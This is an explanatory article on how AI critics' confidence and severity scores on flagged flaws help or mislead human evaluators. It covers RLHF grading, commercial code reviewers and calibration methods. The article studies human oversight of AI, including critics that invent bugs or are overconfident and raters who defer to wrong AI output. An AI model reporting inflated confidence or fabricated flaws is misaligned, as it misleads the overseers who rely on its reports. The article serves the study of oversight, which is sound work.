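# Showing confidence and severity scores on AI-flagged flaws to human evaluators

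## What AI-flagged flaws are and why scores are attached to them

An AI-flagged flaw is a possible mistake that an AI model points out in a piece of work to help a human evaluator judge that work. The work may be a chatbot's answer, a summary or a code change, and the evaluator may be a contractor who grades answers for an AI company or an engineer who decides whether to accept the change. Some systems attach two scores to each flaw: a confidence score for how likely it is to be real, and a severity score for how much it matters if it is. The scores are meant to help evaluators with limited time choose which flaws to check.

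These judgments matter because AI companies train models on them. A language model that has only learned to predict text does not behave like an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method of that name, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies the right name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helps turn such a model into one that answers questions. People compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. If they prefer an answer with a hidden error, training makes the model more likely to produce hidden errors.

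Tests of finished models have the same weak point. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI still ultimately rests on human judgment. Their data give a reason not to hand the whole job to a second AI model, because people catch some things that the AI misses. On 3,957 test items, many of them about deception or unsafe actions by AI systems, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time and groups of three unaided people 62.5%. Yet on 12.7% of all items, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. A system does not automatically benefit from this, however. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the corresponding share was 8.9%, and simply combining human and AI judgments gained only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

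People also miss many flaws, partly because the outputs are long and time is short. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how ChatGPT's remaining mistakes become more subtle as it becomes more accurate, which makes them harder to catch. People who know that a model is usually right may also stop looking for mistakes. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues ran two studies in which evaluators knew that the model was usually but not always correct. The simple forms of help they tested had no overall advantage.

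A critic is an AI model that reads a piece of work and lists possible flaws for a person to check. This can help because checking a flaw is often much easier than finding it. OpenAI published an example from its critic, CriticGPT. A function was supposed to open files only inside the folder "/safedir", and the code enforced this by testing whether a file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around the test by giving another folder a similar name. A folder called "/safedir_private" would pass, for example. Someone reading the code could easily overlook this flaw, but would be unlikely to miss it once it was pointed out.

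### Flags, scores and reliance

A *flag* is a possible flaw that a critic reports, such as the comment on the path test. The *rater* is the person who sees the flags and judges the work, such as the trainer who has to grade that function. Flags can be spurious. OpenAI conceded that models still invent bugs and that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing them. This is the main reason to attach scores to flags.

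The *confidence score* is the critic's stated probability that a flag is real. A critic might give the path-test flag 90% and a vague complaint about error handling 30%. The *severity label* is the critic's rating of how important the flaw would be if it were real. The path-test flaw is critical because it exposes private files, while a misspelt comment in the code is minor even if the critic is certain of it. Either rating can be high when the other is low, so a rater may sensibly check an unlikely but disastrous flaw before a certain but trivial one.

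*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the flags are correct. If the scores are well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 flags marked 70% should be real flaws. Raters can treat the scores as probabilities only if they know the scores are calibrated.

*Over-reliance* means following the AI when it is wrong, as when a rater marks down a correct function because the critic flagged a nonexistent bug with 90% confidence. *Under-reliance* means failing to follow the AI when it is right, as when a rater who has just read five trivial flags dismisses the path-test flag without reading it.

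An average can hide both errors. Shi and colleagues showed some of their raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without the candidates and 61.7% with them. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet by itself got wrong, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on questions it got right. In both cases the raters moved towards the model, even though the researchers had hidden its confidence because they expected it to encourage deference. These are comparisons between groups rather than measured causal effects, and the help took the form of candidate answers, not flags. The same pattern would still be worrying with a critic, because oversight exists for the cases in which the model is wrong.

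### The 2022 experiment

An OpenAI experiment is the natural starting point for scored flags, though its models are now outdated. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. They then gave paid contractors, called labelers, a question about a passage of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and a summary that answered it. The labelers had to write down as many flaws as they could find, reading only as much of the passage as they needed.

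Each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeler wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw that the labeler recorded. For each kind of summary, one labeler worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques from the model. The only score the model gave each critique was a "helpfulness score". The interface removed duplicates, sorted the critiques by this score and displayed it beside each one. Labelers could click a critique to copy it into their own list and edit it there. The labelers, rather than the model, graded the severity of each critique they submitted, from minor to critical. They also rated the whole summary from 1 to 7, where 7 was perfect.

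That score came from the model's own probabilities. The researchers had collected tens of thousands of human verdicts on earlier critiques, each a "Yes" or "No" to whether the critique was valid and helpful, and had trained the model to predict them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers didn't have to let it pick "Yes" or "No". They read off the probability of each and computed

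helpfulness score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Dividing by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" excludes the other words and makes the two options add up to 1.

This score is close to a confidence score, but it predicts a labeler's verdict, which is not the same as the truth, and it combines validity and helpfulness in one number. Saunders and colleagues suspected that it favoured nit-picky critiques over severe ones, and they had not trained a separate model of severity. Evaluators could therefore see high scores on minor flaws. In one printed example, a summary mentioned a woman's four children without naming them, and four almost identical critiques of that omission each scored about 0.94 or 0.95.

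The appendix allows a rough check of the score, since it prints ten randomly chosen summaries with 70 model critiques, each with its score and a human verdict. The human marked as helpful 18 of the 24 critiques that scored 0.7 or higher, and 6 of the 24 that scored below 0.3. The score clearly carried some information, but it was wrong often enough to matter. The sample is too small and has too many near-duplicates to show whether the score was calibrated.

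### What the critiques changed

On the model's own summaries, labelers who saw its critiques submitted at least one critique for 78% of inputs, compared with 54% for unaided labelers. The mean rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with assistance. These two results alone are ambiguous, because labelers who accepted whatever the model suggested would also have submitted more critiques and given lower ratings.

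The writers of the misleading summaries knew where the flaw was, so their summaries can be used to check whether labelers found it. Assisted labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time and unaided labelers 27% (each ±5 points). The writers also judged whether the other critiques were valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers and 73% of those from unaided ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the usual ones. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance. This is the best evidence in the paper that assistance helped. Even so, assisted labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws, and the writers rejected more than a quarter of their critiques.

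Critiques of every severity became more frequent, but minor ones increased the most. This may be because the score favoured nitpicks, which the interface then put at the top of the list, or because most of the flaws left to find in a decent summary are small. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Labelers also found more flaws when they saw a longer list. In an earlier trial, they found 0.74 critiques per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight, and they took around six minutes in each case. Using a score to shorten the list is therefore likely to make evaluators miss some flaws they would have found with a longer one.

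Finding more flaws is useful but doesn't guarantee a better verdict. This matters for RLHF, which relies on comparisons between answers. Before settling on the critique-finding task, Saunders and colleagues tried using critiques to help labelers choose the better of two answers, and treated the verdict of five unaided people as the truth. Human-written critiques improved the choices by a statistically significant amount, while the improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the noise.

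The experiment is evidence that critiques help raters, but it didn't test whether the scores added anything. Every assisted labeler saw the scores, with the critiques sorted by them, and no group received the same critiques with the scores hidden or the order shuffled. The scores may have steered labelers to the better critiques, or labelers may have ignored them. In one published example, about the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury, a labeler took up a critique with a displayed score of 0.04, graded it as medium, and missed the planted flaw. This single case could be used to argue for showing scores, since the labeler should have heeded the low one, or just as easily to argue against it.

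### Scores in today's tools

Scored flags have since moved into ordinary software work. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* is a guide for companies that want an AI reviewer on their own servers. Its main template requires a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a priority from 0 to 3 for every finding, and prints both in the comment that engineers read. On the code-hosting site GitHub, OpenAI's reviewer posts only issues of the two top priorities, P0 and P1, according to *Codex code review in GitHub*. People therefore never see a serious flaw that it has labeled too low. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a reviewer that tags each finding as "Important", "Nit" or "Pre-existing" and sorts by severity. The tags neither approve nor block a change, so people still make that decision.

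The companies' evidence for these tools is more about the flags than the scores. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic reported that the share of its own code changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This figure is Anthropic's own count for its own product, and it doesn't show how many of the comments were correct or how engineers used the severity tags.

It is less clear how far AI companies use critics in the judgments that train their models. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to build critics into its RLHF work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) maintained that nobody had documented a leading AI company using scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes critics, in production. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI was describing a plan, not a documented use. With so little documentation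 from AI companies, much of the observable evidence about scored flags comes from engineers reviewing code, whose aims differ from those of contractors grading answers.

Adding scores by default calls for caution. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) notes that in AI-assisted peer review, a detailed critique affects which issues a human supervisor attends to, even without scores. Adding a score is a more deliberate way to direct that attention. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind in which raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict together. The 2022 experiment could not show whether scores direct a rater's trust to the right flags, or what happens to the rater's judgment when the scores are wrong.

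## Deciding what the confidence and severity scores mean

The helpfulness score in OpenAI's 2022 experiment combined validity and usefulness, so a labeler could not tell which one a high score reflected. Designers can avoid this by deciding what each score means before training a critic to produce it. Interfaces tend to confuse four quantities: the probability that a flag is real, the probability that the AI's verdict on the whole work is right, the harm the flaw does if it is real, and the urgency of fixing it.

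### Four quantities

The probability that a flag is real depends on who decides what counts as real. The strictest standard is *adjudicated validity*, meaning someone has checked the flag carefully and independently of the rater's first reaction. Clicks are much easier to collect. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to every comment from its code reviewer, tells users to click thumbs-down if a comment was "wrong or noisy", and uses the counts to tune the reviewer. A false alarm and a correct but trivial remark therefore get the same click. A score trained only on such clicks would predict whether users like a comment, as would one trained on whether authors change their code in response.

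The AI's overall verdict needs its own probability. OpenAI's template for companies that run their own reviewer has the model declare a code change correct or incorrect and attach a confidence from 0 to 1. Engineers see this number in a summary comment, labeled "Confidence", and the score on each flag has the same label. OpenAI's sample prompt explains only the verdict's confidence. The template gives only the range for each flag's score, so 0.7 could mean either that the flaw probably exists or that the author should probably act on it.

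The probability that the code is incorrect can be much higher than the probability that any one flag is real. Suppose a critic raises three independent flags, each with a 50% chance of being real, and any one of them would make the code incorrect. The chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, so the critic should be fairly sure that the code is incorrect. A rater who applied the 87.5% to each flag would trust the flags far too much.

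A verdict that the work is correct can also be wrong because of flaws that nobody flagged. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 code changes, each known to contain a particular defect. The best systems found only about a third of these defects, according to the language models that graded them. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, such as GPT-5.2, but high confidence in every displayed flag is still no evidence that the list is complete.

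CodeRabbit, a company that sells an AI code reviewer, explains its confidence scores well. Its tool rates how ready a change is to merge into the main codebase and shows a confidence of high, medium or low beside the rating. CodeRabbit's *Understand findings* explains that a low-confidence "Ready" means the tool lacked enough information, and advises engineers to rely on their own reading when they see one.

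Harm is the loss that a flaw would cause if it were real. It includes the chance that a real flaw ever does damage, which is easy to confuse with the chance that the flaw exists. The severity scale used by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, considers both impact and ease of attack. It rates a flaw that can crash or slow down a system as low if an attacker needs access to the system, and as medium if the flaw can be attacked over the internet. A critic could be certain that a flaw requiring access exists and still rate it low.

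Urgency is how soon someone should act. It often goes along with harm, which may be why the two get confused. AWS defines a "Critical" issue as one to address immediately, and Anthropic defines "Important" as a bug to fix before merging. But a flaw that exposes private files can wait if it is in a prototype nobody runs yet, and a misspelt name is urgent if it is in an announcement that goes out in an hour. CodeRabbit also labels how much effort a fix would take and how much the fix would gain, and notes that a critical flaw can still be a poor choice to fix within the current change.

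Severity labels in code review help an engineer decide what to fix and when. A contractor grading a chatbot's answer doesn't fix anything, and needs to know how much a flaw should lower the grade. Designers who borrow these labels for grading should make severity describe only the harm a flaw does, not how urgently it needs fixing.

### When to accept, reject or check a flag

Separating these quantities lets us work out what a rater should do with honest scores. The rater can accept or reject a flag without checking it, or check it before deciding. Let *p* be the probability that the flagged flaw is real, *L* the loss from a wrong decision about it, and *c* the effort of checking it, with *L* and *c* in the same units, such as minutes of work.

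Accepting the flag is a mistake only if it is spurious. This has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. Rejecting it is a mistake only if it is real, so the expected cost is *pL*. Checking always costs *c*, and costs nothing more if the check gives the right answer. The rater should choose the cheapest of the three. Here are two flags with *c* = 2:

| Flag | *p* | *L* | Accept | Reject | Check | Best choice |
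|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable but trivial | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | Accept |
| Doubtful but severe | 0.2 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 2 | Check |

The severe flag is four times as likely to be spurious as real, and it is still the one that deserves the rater's time.

In general, a rater who doesn't check should accept flags with *p* above 0.5 and reject those below it, for an expected loss of *L* times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Checking is worthwhile only when *c* is less than this loss. The smaller probability is at most 0.5, so checking can be worthwhile only if *L* is more than twice *c*. If *c* is 2, for example, flags with an *L* of 4 or less aren't worth checking, and flags with an *L* of 20 are worth checking only when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9.

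Multiplying the two scores into a single "importance" number would remove information the rater needs to decide whether to accept, reject or check a flag. A certain typo (*p* = 1, *L* = 1) and a doubtful catastrophe (*p* = 0.05, *L* = 20) both have an importance of 1. The rater should accept the typo, because doing so has an expected loss of 0. For the catastrophe, the expected loss is 19 for accepting, 1 for rejecting and 2 for checking, so the rater should reject it. If the loss from checking were only 0.5, the rater should check the catastrophe and still accept the typo.

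The product is also a poor guide to which flags to check first. If three flags all have an *L* of 20 and probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, their products are 18, 10 and 4, so the first ranks highest. But with *c* = 2, checking the first flag gains nothing, because accepting it unchecked also has an expected loss of 2. Checking the second saves 8 compared with the best unchecked choice, and checking the third saves 2.

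### What the rule assumes

The rule treats *p* as a calibrated probability and *L* as a number, but severity labels are words. Someone therefore has to decide how many minor flaws are as bad as one critical flaw. Translation evaluators do this by giving each level of error a fixed weight.

It also assumes that a check always gives the right answer. The 2022 experiment gives reason to doubt this, since many of the critiques that labelers chose to submit were invalid. Suppose a check is wrong 10% of the time and the rater always follows it. The expected loss from checking is then *c* + 0.1*L*. For the doubtful but severe flag, this is 4, which is no better than rejecting the flag unchecked.

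The last assumption is that wrongly accepting a flag causes the same loss as missing a real flaw. This is reasonable for grading, where the same number of points is at stake either way, but less so for code, where an engineer who believes a spurious security warning may only add a redundant safeguard. If that loss is 1 instead of 20, accepting the doubtful but severe flag has an expected loss of 0.8 and becomes the best choice. The loss could be much larger if the engineer damages working code while trying to fix it.

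A rule from OpenAI's own code-review team allows the two mistakes to have different costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wrote that they wanted flags that maximize

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm).

This formula is about which flags a tool should show, while the accept, reject or check rule is about what a rater should do with a flag on the screen. If the penalty for a false alarm is 1, the doubtful but severe flag scores 0.2 × 20 − 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 and is worth showing. The probable but trivial one scores 0.9 × 1 − 2 − 0.1 × 1 = −1.2, so the tool should hide it. However, the formula subtracts 2 for verification from every flag. A rater willing to accept trivial flags unchecked would be better off seeing this one, because the expected loss is 0.9 from missing it and 0.1 from accepting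 it. Whether the tool should hide it therefore depends on whether raters check every flag they see.

Trębacz and colleagues presented the formula as an aim and did not describe computing it for each flag. They accepted finding somewhat fewer flaws to get fewer false alarms, because they expected engineers to abandon a noisy tool. They called this balance an "opinionated guess" and let teams change it. For automated checks used while training a model to write code, they recommended catching as many mistakes as possible, even with more false alarms. A threshold that suits engineers may therefore be wrong for people whose judgments train a model.

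### What current code reviewers compute and show

None of the products in the table below, which summarizes their documentation, gives users everything they need to apply the rule. One of these products is Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. In May 2026, GitHub added severity labels to Copilot's review comments to help users decide which comments to address and when (GitHub, 2026).

| Reviewer | Confidence in each flag | Severity or priority of each flag | Rating of the whole change |
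|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex, self-hosted template for GitHub | Shown, from 0 to 1 | Shown, from P0 to P3 | Correct or incorrect, with confidence from 0 to 1 |
| OpenAI Codex, self-hosted template for GitLab | Shown, from 0 to 1 | None | Correct or incorrect, with confidence from 0 to 1 |
| OpenAI Codex, hosted service on GitHub | None described | Only P0 and P1 flags appear | None described |
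| Anthropic Code Review, hosted service | None described | Shown as Important, Nit or Pre-existing | None, only a count of flags at each level |
| Anthropic Code Review, plugin | Computed from 0 to 100, and used as a filter | None described | None described |
| CodeRabbit | None described | Shown, from critical to trivial | Readiness to merge, with high, medium or low confidence |
| GitHub Copilot | None described | Shown as High, Medium or Low | None described |

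OpenAI's template for GitHub comes closest because it shows both scores for every flag, but the engineer still has to estimate how much effort a check would take and how much harm each priority level, from P0 to P3, represents. The template for GitLab, another code-hosting site, omits the priority, so the engineer sees the confidence score but has to judge severity from the text.

Severity labels are much more common than visible confidence scores, but several tools that don't show confidence still use it to decide which flags to post. By default, Anthropic's plugin posts only flags with a confidence score of at least 80 out of 100. If that score were a true probability, the plugin would post the probable but trivial flag from the example and hide the doubtful but severe one, even though only the severe one is worth checking. A filter on priority alone, like the one in OpenAI's hosted service,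 would post the severe flag and hide the trivial one if the critic had rated the severe flag P0 or P1.

Requiring both high confidence and high severity is stricter still. Anthropic suggests the instruction "only report if near-certain and severe" for less important folders in its advice on customizing the hosted service. This instruction removes both example flags. That may be sensible where engineers have little time and mistakes do little damage, but a rater whose job is to catch rare disasters would lose the flags that most need a human check.

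Anthropic's command for reviewing code on an engineer's own computer lets the user choose an effort level. At low and medium effort, it reports only the flags with the highest confidence. At higher effort, it reviews more broadly and may include less certain flags. Anthropic doesn't describe a score that would separate the certain flags from the uncertain ones in the longer list, so the user knows only that the flags are less reliable on average.

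Tools can also change *c*, the effort needed to check a flag. Each comment from Anthropic's hosted service includes an expandable section explaining why the reviewer raised the flag and how it verified the problem. If this makes checking quicker, more flags become worth checking, even though their confidence and severity haven't changed.

Ratings of whole code changes can also be confused with ratings of single flaws. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* proposes rating every code change from low to critical risk. The system would show the level and a confidence, but not the underlying numerical score. Changes involving some subjects would have a minimum level, and any change to payment processing would be rated critical. A flawless change could therefore get the same label that other tools give a disastrous bug. The proposal leaves open what a reviewer should do with a "High"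 rating. CodeRabbit's similar "Merge Risk" rating runs from minimal to critical, and CodeRabbit also uses "critical" for single flaws.

### Severity levels, priorities and categories

Severity levels rank flaws but don't specify how much worse one level is than another, such as critical compared with major. CodeRabbit defines critical flaws as those that could cause system failures, security breaches or data loss, and trivial ones as low-impact suggestions about code quality. A rater can sort flags by level but cannot calculate with the levels until someone assigns numbers to them.

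Priorities are also ordered, but they express what a team wants done. OpenAI advises teams that want to hear about typos in documentation to add the instruction "Treat typos in docs as P1." The hosted service then posts the typos, although they are no more harmful than before. Anthropic similarly lets teams redefine "Important", and suggests a narrower definition for a prototype than for software in use. This flexibility suits engineers, who know their own projects, but it would be a problem for a company that pools grades from many raters, because "P1" would have to mean the same thing for every rater.

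Severity and priority can differ even within one tool. CodeRabbit's overview page gives items both a severity and a priority from p1 to p4, but doesn't explain how CodeRabbit assigns the priority. According to CodeRabbit's *Glossary*, the tool, on its quietest setting, posts critical and major issues as separate comments only if they are "also high-impact", and puts everything else in collapsed sections. The glossary entry does not define impact, so a user cannot tell why one major issue gets its own comment and another is collapsed.

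Other labels have no order. CodeRabbit sorts flags by area, such as security or performance, and by type: "potential issue", "refactor suggestion" (a proposal to restructure working code) or "nitpick". CodeRabbit says the three types are not a scale from serious to trivial, since a nitpick can be about security. Similarly, Anthropic's "Pre-existing" label records that a bug was in the code before the current change, and that bug could be worse than anything marked "Important".

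Researchers also have to be careful with these labels. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) studied how AI tools review code changes written by other AI tools. They sorted CodeRabbit's comments by their printed headers, which were the three types and a fourth, "verification". Although their data files have a column called "severity", they declined to interpret the headers as an ordered severity scale. Refactoring suggestions made up 35.0% of CodeRabbit's comments on changes by Claude Code, compared with 10.5% for Copilot. These percentages show that the mix of comments differed, but not which tool makes the worse mistakes. The researchers also warned that the difference may come from the changes themselves rather than the reviewer.

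Keeping the labels separate lets evaluators ask more precise questions. In Pereira and colleagues' test, each defect had a severity of low, medium or high, as well as an unordered category and type of impact. A reviewer built on GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium-severity ones. Grouping defects by impact also showed that detection of compatibility defects rose from 12.8% to 43.6% when the same model critiqued and revised its own review. However, a language model assigned all the labels, so both comparisons depend on the labels' accuracy.

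## Producing a confidence score for each flag and testing it

A critic can print "90%" next to a flag whether or not 90% of such flags are correct. The rule for accepting, rejecting or checking flags needs calibrated scores, and designers can test calibration only by checking a sample of flags. They can get the scores from the critic, another model or repeated runs, then correct them using flags that experts have checked.

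### Asking the critic or reading its probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the critic to state a probability with each flag, as OpenAI's self-hosted template does. This needs only a prompt, so it works with any model, but some models are much better at it than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. It graded them with the Brier score, a measure of error explained below. Someone who guesses at random and says "25%" each time gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the newest Google models in the test, so newer models are not necessarily well calibrated.

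The results were much worse in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026), where 13 models, most of them apparently small, evaluated their own work. Over 17,420 predictions, average confidence was only 0.005 higher when the models were right than when they were wrong. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, average confidence was higher when the models were wrong. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, also found that stated confidence matched correctness poorly across 14 kinds of labeling task.

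*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If critics behave the same way, their scores will be most inflated on difficult flags, where raters most need help.

If the critic's token probabilities are available, the designer can also ask it whether a flag is real and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", as Saunders and colleagues did for their helpfulness score. Many commercial models don't give users these probabilities.

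Token probabilities are often better for ranking answers than for estimating how likely each one is to be right. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) measured ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model Qwen3 30B averaged 0.81 over seven datasets, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 12 percentage points. The paper reports that this gap was particularly large in models trained with reinforcement learning, a group that includes most of today's assistants.

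Designers who have labeled examples and access to a model's internal activity can also train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on that activity to estimate confidence. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes this for AI judges, which it says are known to be overconfident.

### Using a separate judge or repeated runs

A designer can also train a separate model to judge whether a flag is valid. Training requires flags that experts have already marked as real or spurious, and the judge must be able to inspect the work itself. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CRJudgeBench*, built such a judge for code-review comments. Experts marked 764 comments by human reviewers as technically correct and 65 as incorrect. Because so few were incorrect, the researchers made 370 more by taking correct comments and reversing a statement, changing a name in the code or attaching the comment to the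 wrong place.

General-purpose models accepted almost every comment. In a test set of 359 comments, 64% were correct. Claude Opus 5 accepted 95% of the comments, and 66% of those it accepted were correct, so its approval raised the probability that a comment was correct by only about two percentage points. It rejected 12% of the incorrect comments, and GPT-5.5 rejected 9%. Sentinel, a smaller model that Pan and colleagues trained to look for evidence in the code, rejected 38%.

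Sentinel's rejections were much more informative than its approvals, since 94% of the comments it rejected were incorrect. A designer could reasonably give a low confidence score to a flag that such a judge rejects, but the judge's approval is weak evidence for a high score. These rates may differ for critics, because the mistakes they make naturally may be harder or easier to spot than a reversed statement.

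Another method is to run the critic several times and count how often it raises the same flag. If it does so in 7 of 10 runs, the raw score is 70%. This takes several times as much computing and requires a way to tell whether two differently worded flags describe the same flaw. It also gives a high score to a mistaken flag if the critic makes the same mistake every time.

Using several different models doesn't fully solve this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three other models on 12 items from each of two datasets that one judge model had confidently gotten wrong. The other models gave the same wrong answer in 33 of 36 verdicts on one dataset and 35 of 36 on the other. If the models' errors were independent, the expected counts would be about 18 and 15.

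Requiring AI reviewers to agree can also remove real flaws. The code-review system in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) deletes any comment that only one of its AI reviewers raised, then has other models score the rest again. This reduces false alarms, but the engineer never sees a subtle flaw that only one reviewer noticed.

### Rescaling the raw score

All these methods produce a raw score that may be too high or too low. Rescaling corrects it using adjudicated flags. The most common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve:

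calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w × raw score + b)).

Platt scaling fits the numbers *w* and *b* to the adjudicated flags. With *w* = 4 and *b* = −3, for example, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.65 and a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.27. Temperature scaling fits only one number, which makes all the scores either more extreme or less extreme. Isotonic regression fits a step function that can have any number of steps but never decreases. It can follow more complicated patterns than Platt scaling but is more likely to fit noise in a small sample.

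Rescaling confidence scores can't make a critic better at telling real flags from spurious ones. Platt and temperature scaling normally leave the order of the flags unchanged. If the critic gives 90% to real and spurious flags equally often, rescaling might change that score to 55%, but the rater still won't know which flags to trust.

Basing a confidence score on better evidence can help more than recalibrating the original score. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) compared scores for deciding which of a model's answers to accept automatically and which to send for review. When each review counted as a loss of 0.25, the average loss was 0.260 with the original score, 0.246 after recalibration with isotonic regression, and 0.191 with a calibrated verifier, a separate model that checks the answers. The comparison assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and leaves out the time needed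 to run the verifier.

### Testing the scores

To test a score, designers should take a random sample of flags, including low-confidence ones that the interface would normally hide. Without seeing the scores, experts then judge whether each flag points to a real flaw, because a label of "95%" could influence them. The sample must not include flags used to rescale the score, or the score will look better than it is.

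Experts need more than a list of known flaws to check the flags against, since the critic may have found something new. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) deals with this by sorting AI review comments into three groups. "Confirmed" comments match an issue that a human reviewer raised, "plausible" ones are factually correct but absent from the human reviews, and "fabricated" ones make false claims or refer to code that wasn't in the model's input. A test that counted every plausible comment as spurious would make the critic look overconfident. Removing flags that experts can't settle is also a problem, because the test then covers only the clearer cases.

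Suppose experts have checked 100 flags and found the following:

| Stated confidence | Flags | Real flags | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| 20% | 20 | 2 | 10% |

A reliability diagram plots the stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated score lie on the diagonal. Here all three lie below it, so the critic is overconfident. But each point's position is uncertain. With only 20 flags in the lowest group, the true share for that group could plausibly be from about 3% to 30%.

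Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of flags in each group:

ECE = 0.4 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.4| + 0.2 × |0.2 − 0.1| = 0.14.

The stated confidence is thus off by 14 percentage points on average. When scores take many values, testers have to group them into ranges called bins, and the expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where they draw the boundaries.

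The Brier score is the average squared difference between each flag's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 for a real flag and 0 for a spurious one. It doesn't use bins, and lower is better. The squared difference is 0.81 for a spurious flag marked 90% and 0.01 for a real flag marked 90%. In the example, the Brier score is 0.200.

The Brier score can be split into three parts, where "overall" is the share of all flags that are real, 50% in this example:

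| Part | Calculation for each group, averaged over all flags | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | (stated − observed)² | 0.022 |
| Resolution | (observed − overall)² | 0.072 |
| Uncertainty | overall × (1 − overall) | 0.250 |

The Brier score is calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty: 0.022 − 0.072 + 0.250 = 0.200. Changing the labels from 90%, 60% and 20% to 80%, 40% and 10% would remove the calibration error and lower the Brier score to 0.178. To lower it further, the critic would have to get better at separating real flags from spurious ones.

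The split also shows why ECE is not enough. A critic that marks every flag 50% has an ECE of 0 on this sample and a Brier score of 0.250, but its scores have no resolution, so they don't help evaluators choose which flags to check.

Brier scores from different samples aren't directly comparable, because the score's uncertainty component depends on the share of flags that are real. If only 10% are real, a critic that gives every flag 10% confidence gets a score of 0.09 without distinguishing any flag from another. Papers also differ in what they mean by "calibration". *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), for example, uses the word for how well confidence ranks outcomes, which is closer to resolution.

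### Calibration in automated code revision

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (April 2026) shows that a confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless. Lin, Liu and colleagues had 14 open models fix bugs, repair security weaknesses and revise code in response to review comments. They measured each model's confidence in its own revisions rather than in flags, but the scoring problem is similar. For each task, they fitted Platt scaling on 1,615 to 1,917 examples and tested it on 777 to 1,041 others.

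The usual raw score is the average probability of all the tokens, or pieces of text, in a revision. Most tokens are routine, so the average is high even when the model gives the one edit that matters a low probability. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.40, the average is 0.96. Lin and colleagues proposed using the lowest token probability instead, which is 0.40 in this example.

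They divided the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and counted how many contained rescaled scores. In bug fixing, the averages fell in a single bin for five of the 14 models and in only two or three bins for the rest. Some of these averages still had the lowest ECE for their model. The lowest-probability score fell in five to nine bins, with an ECE of 0.04 to 0.08.

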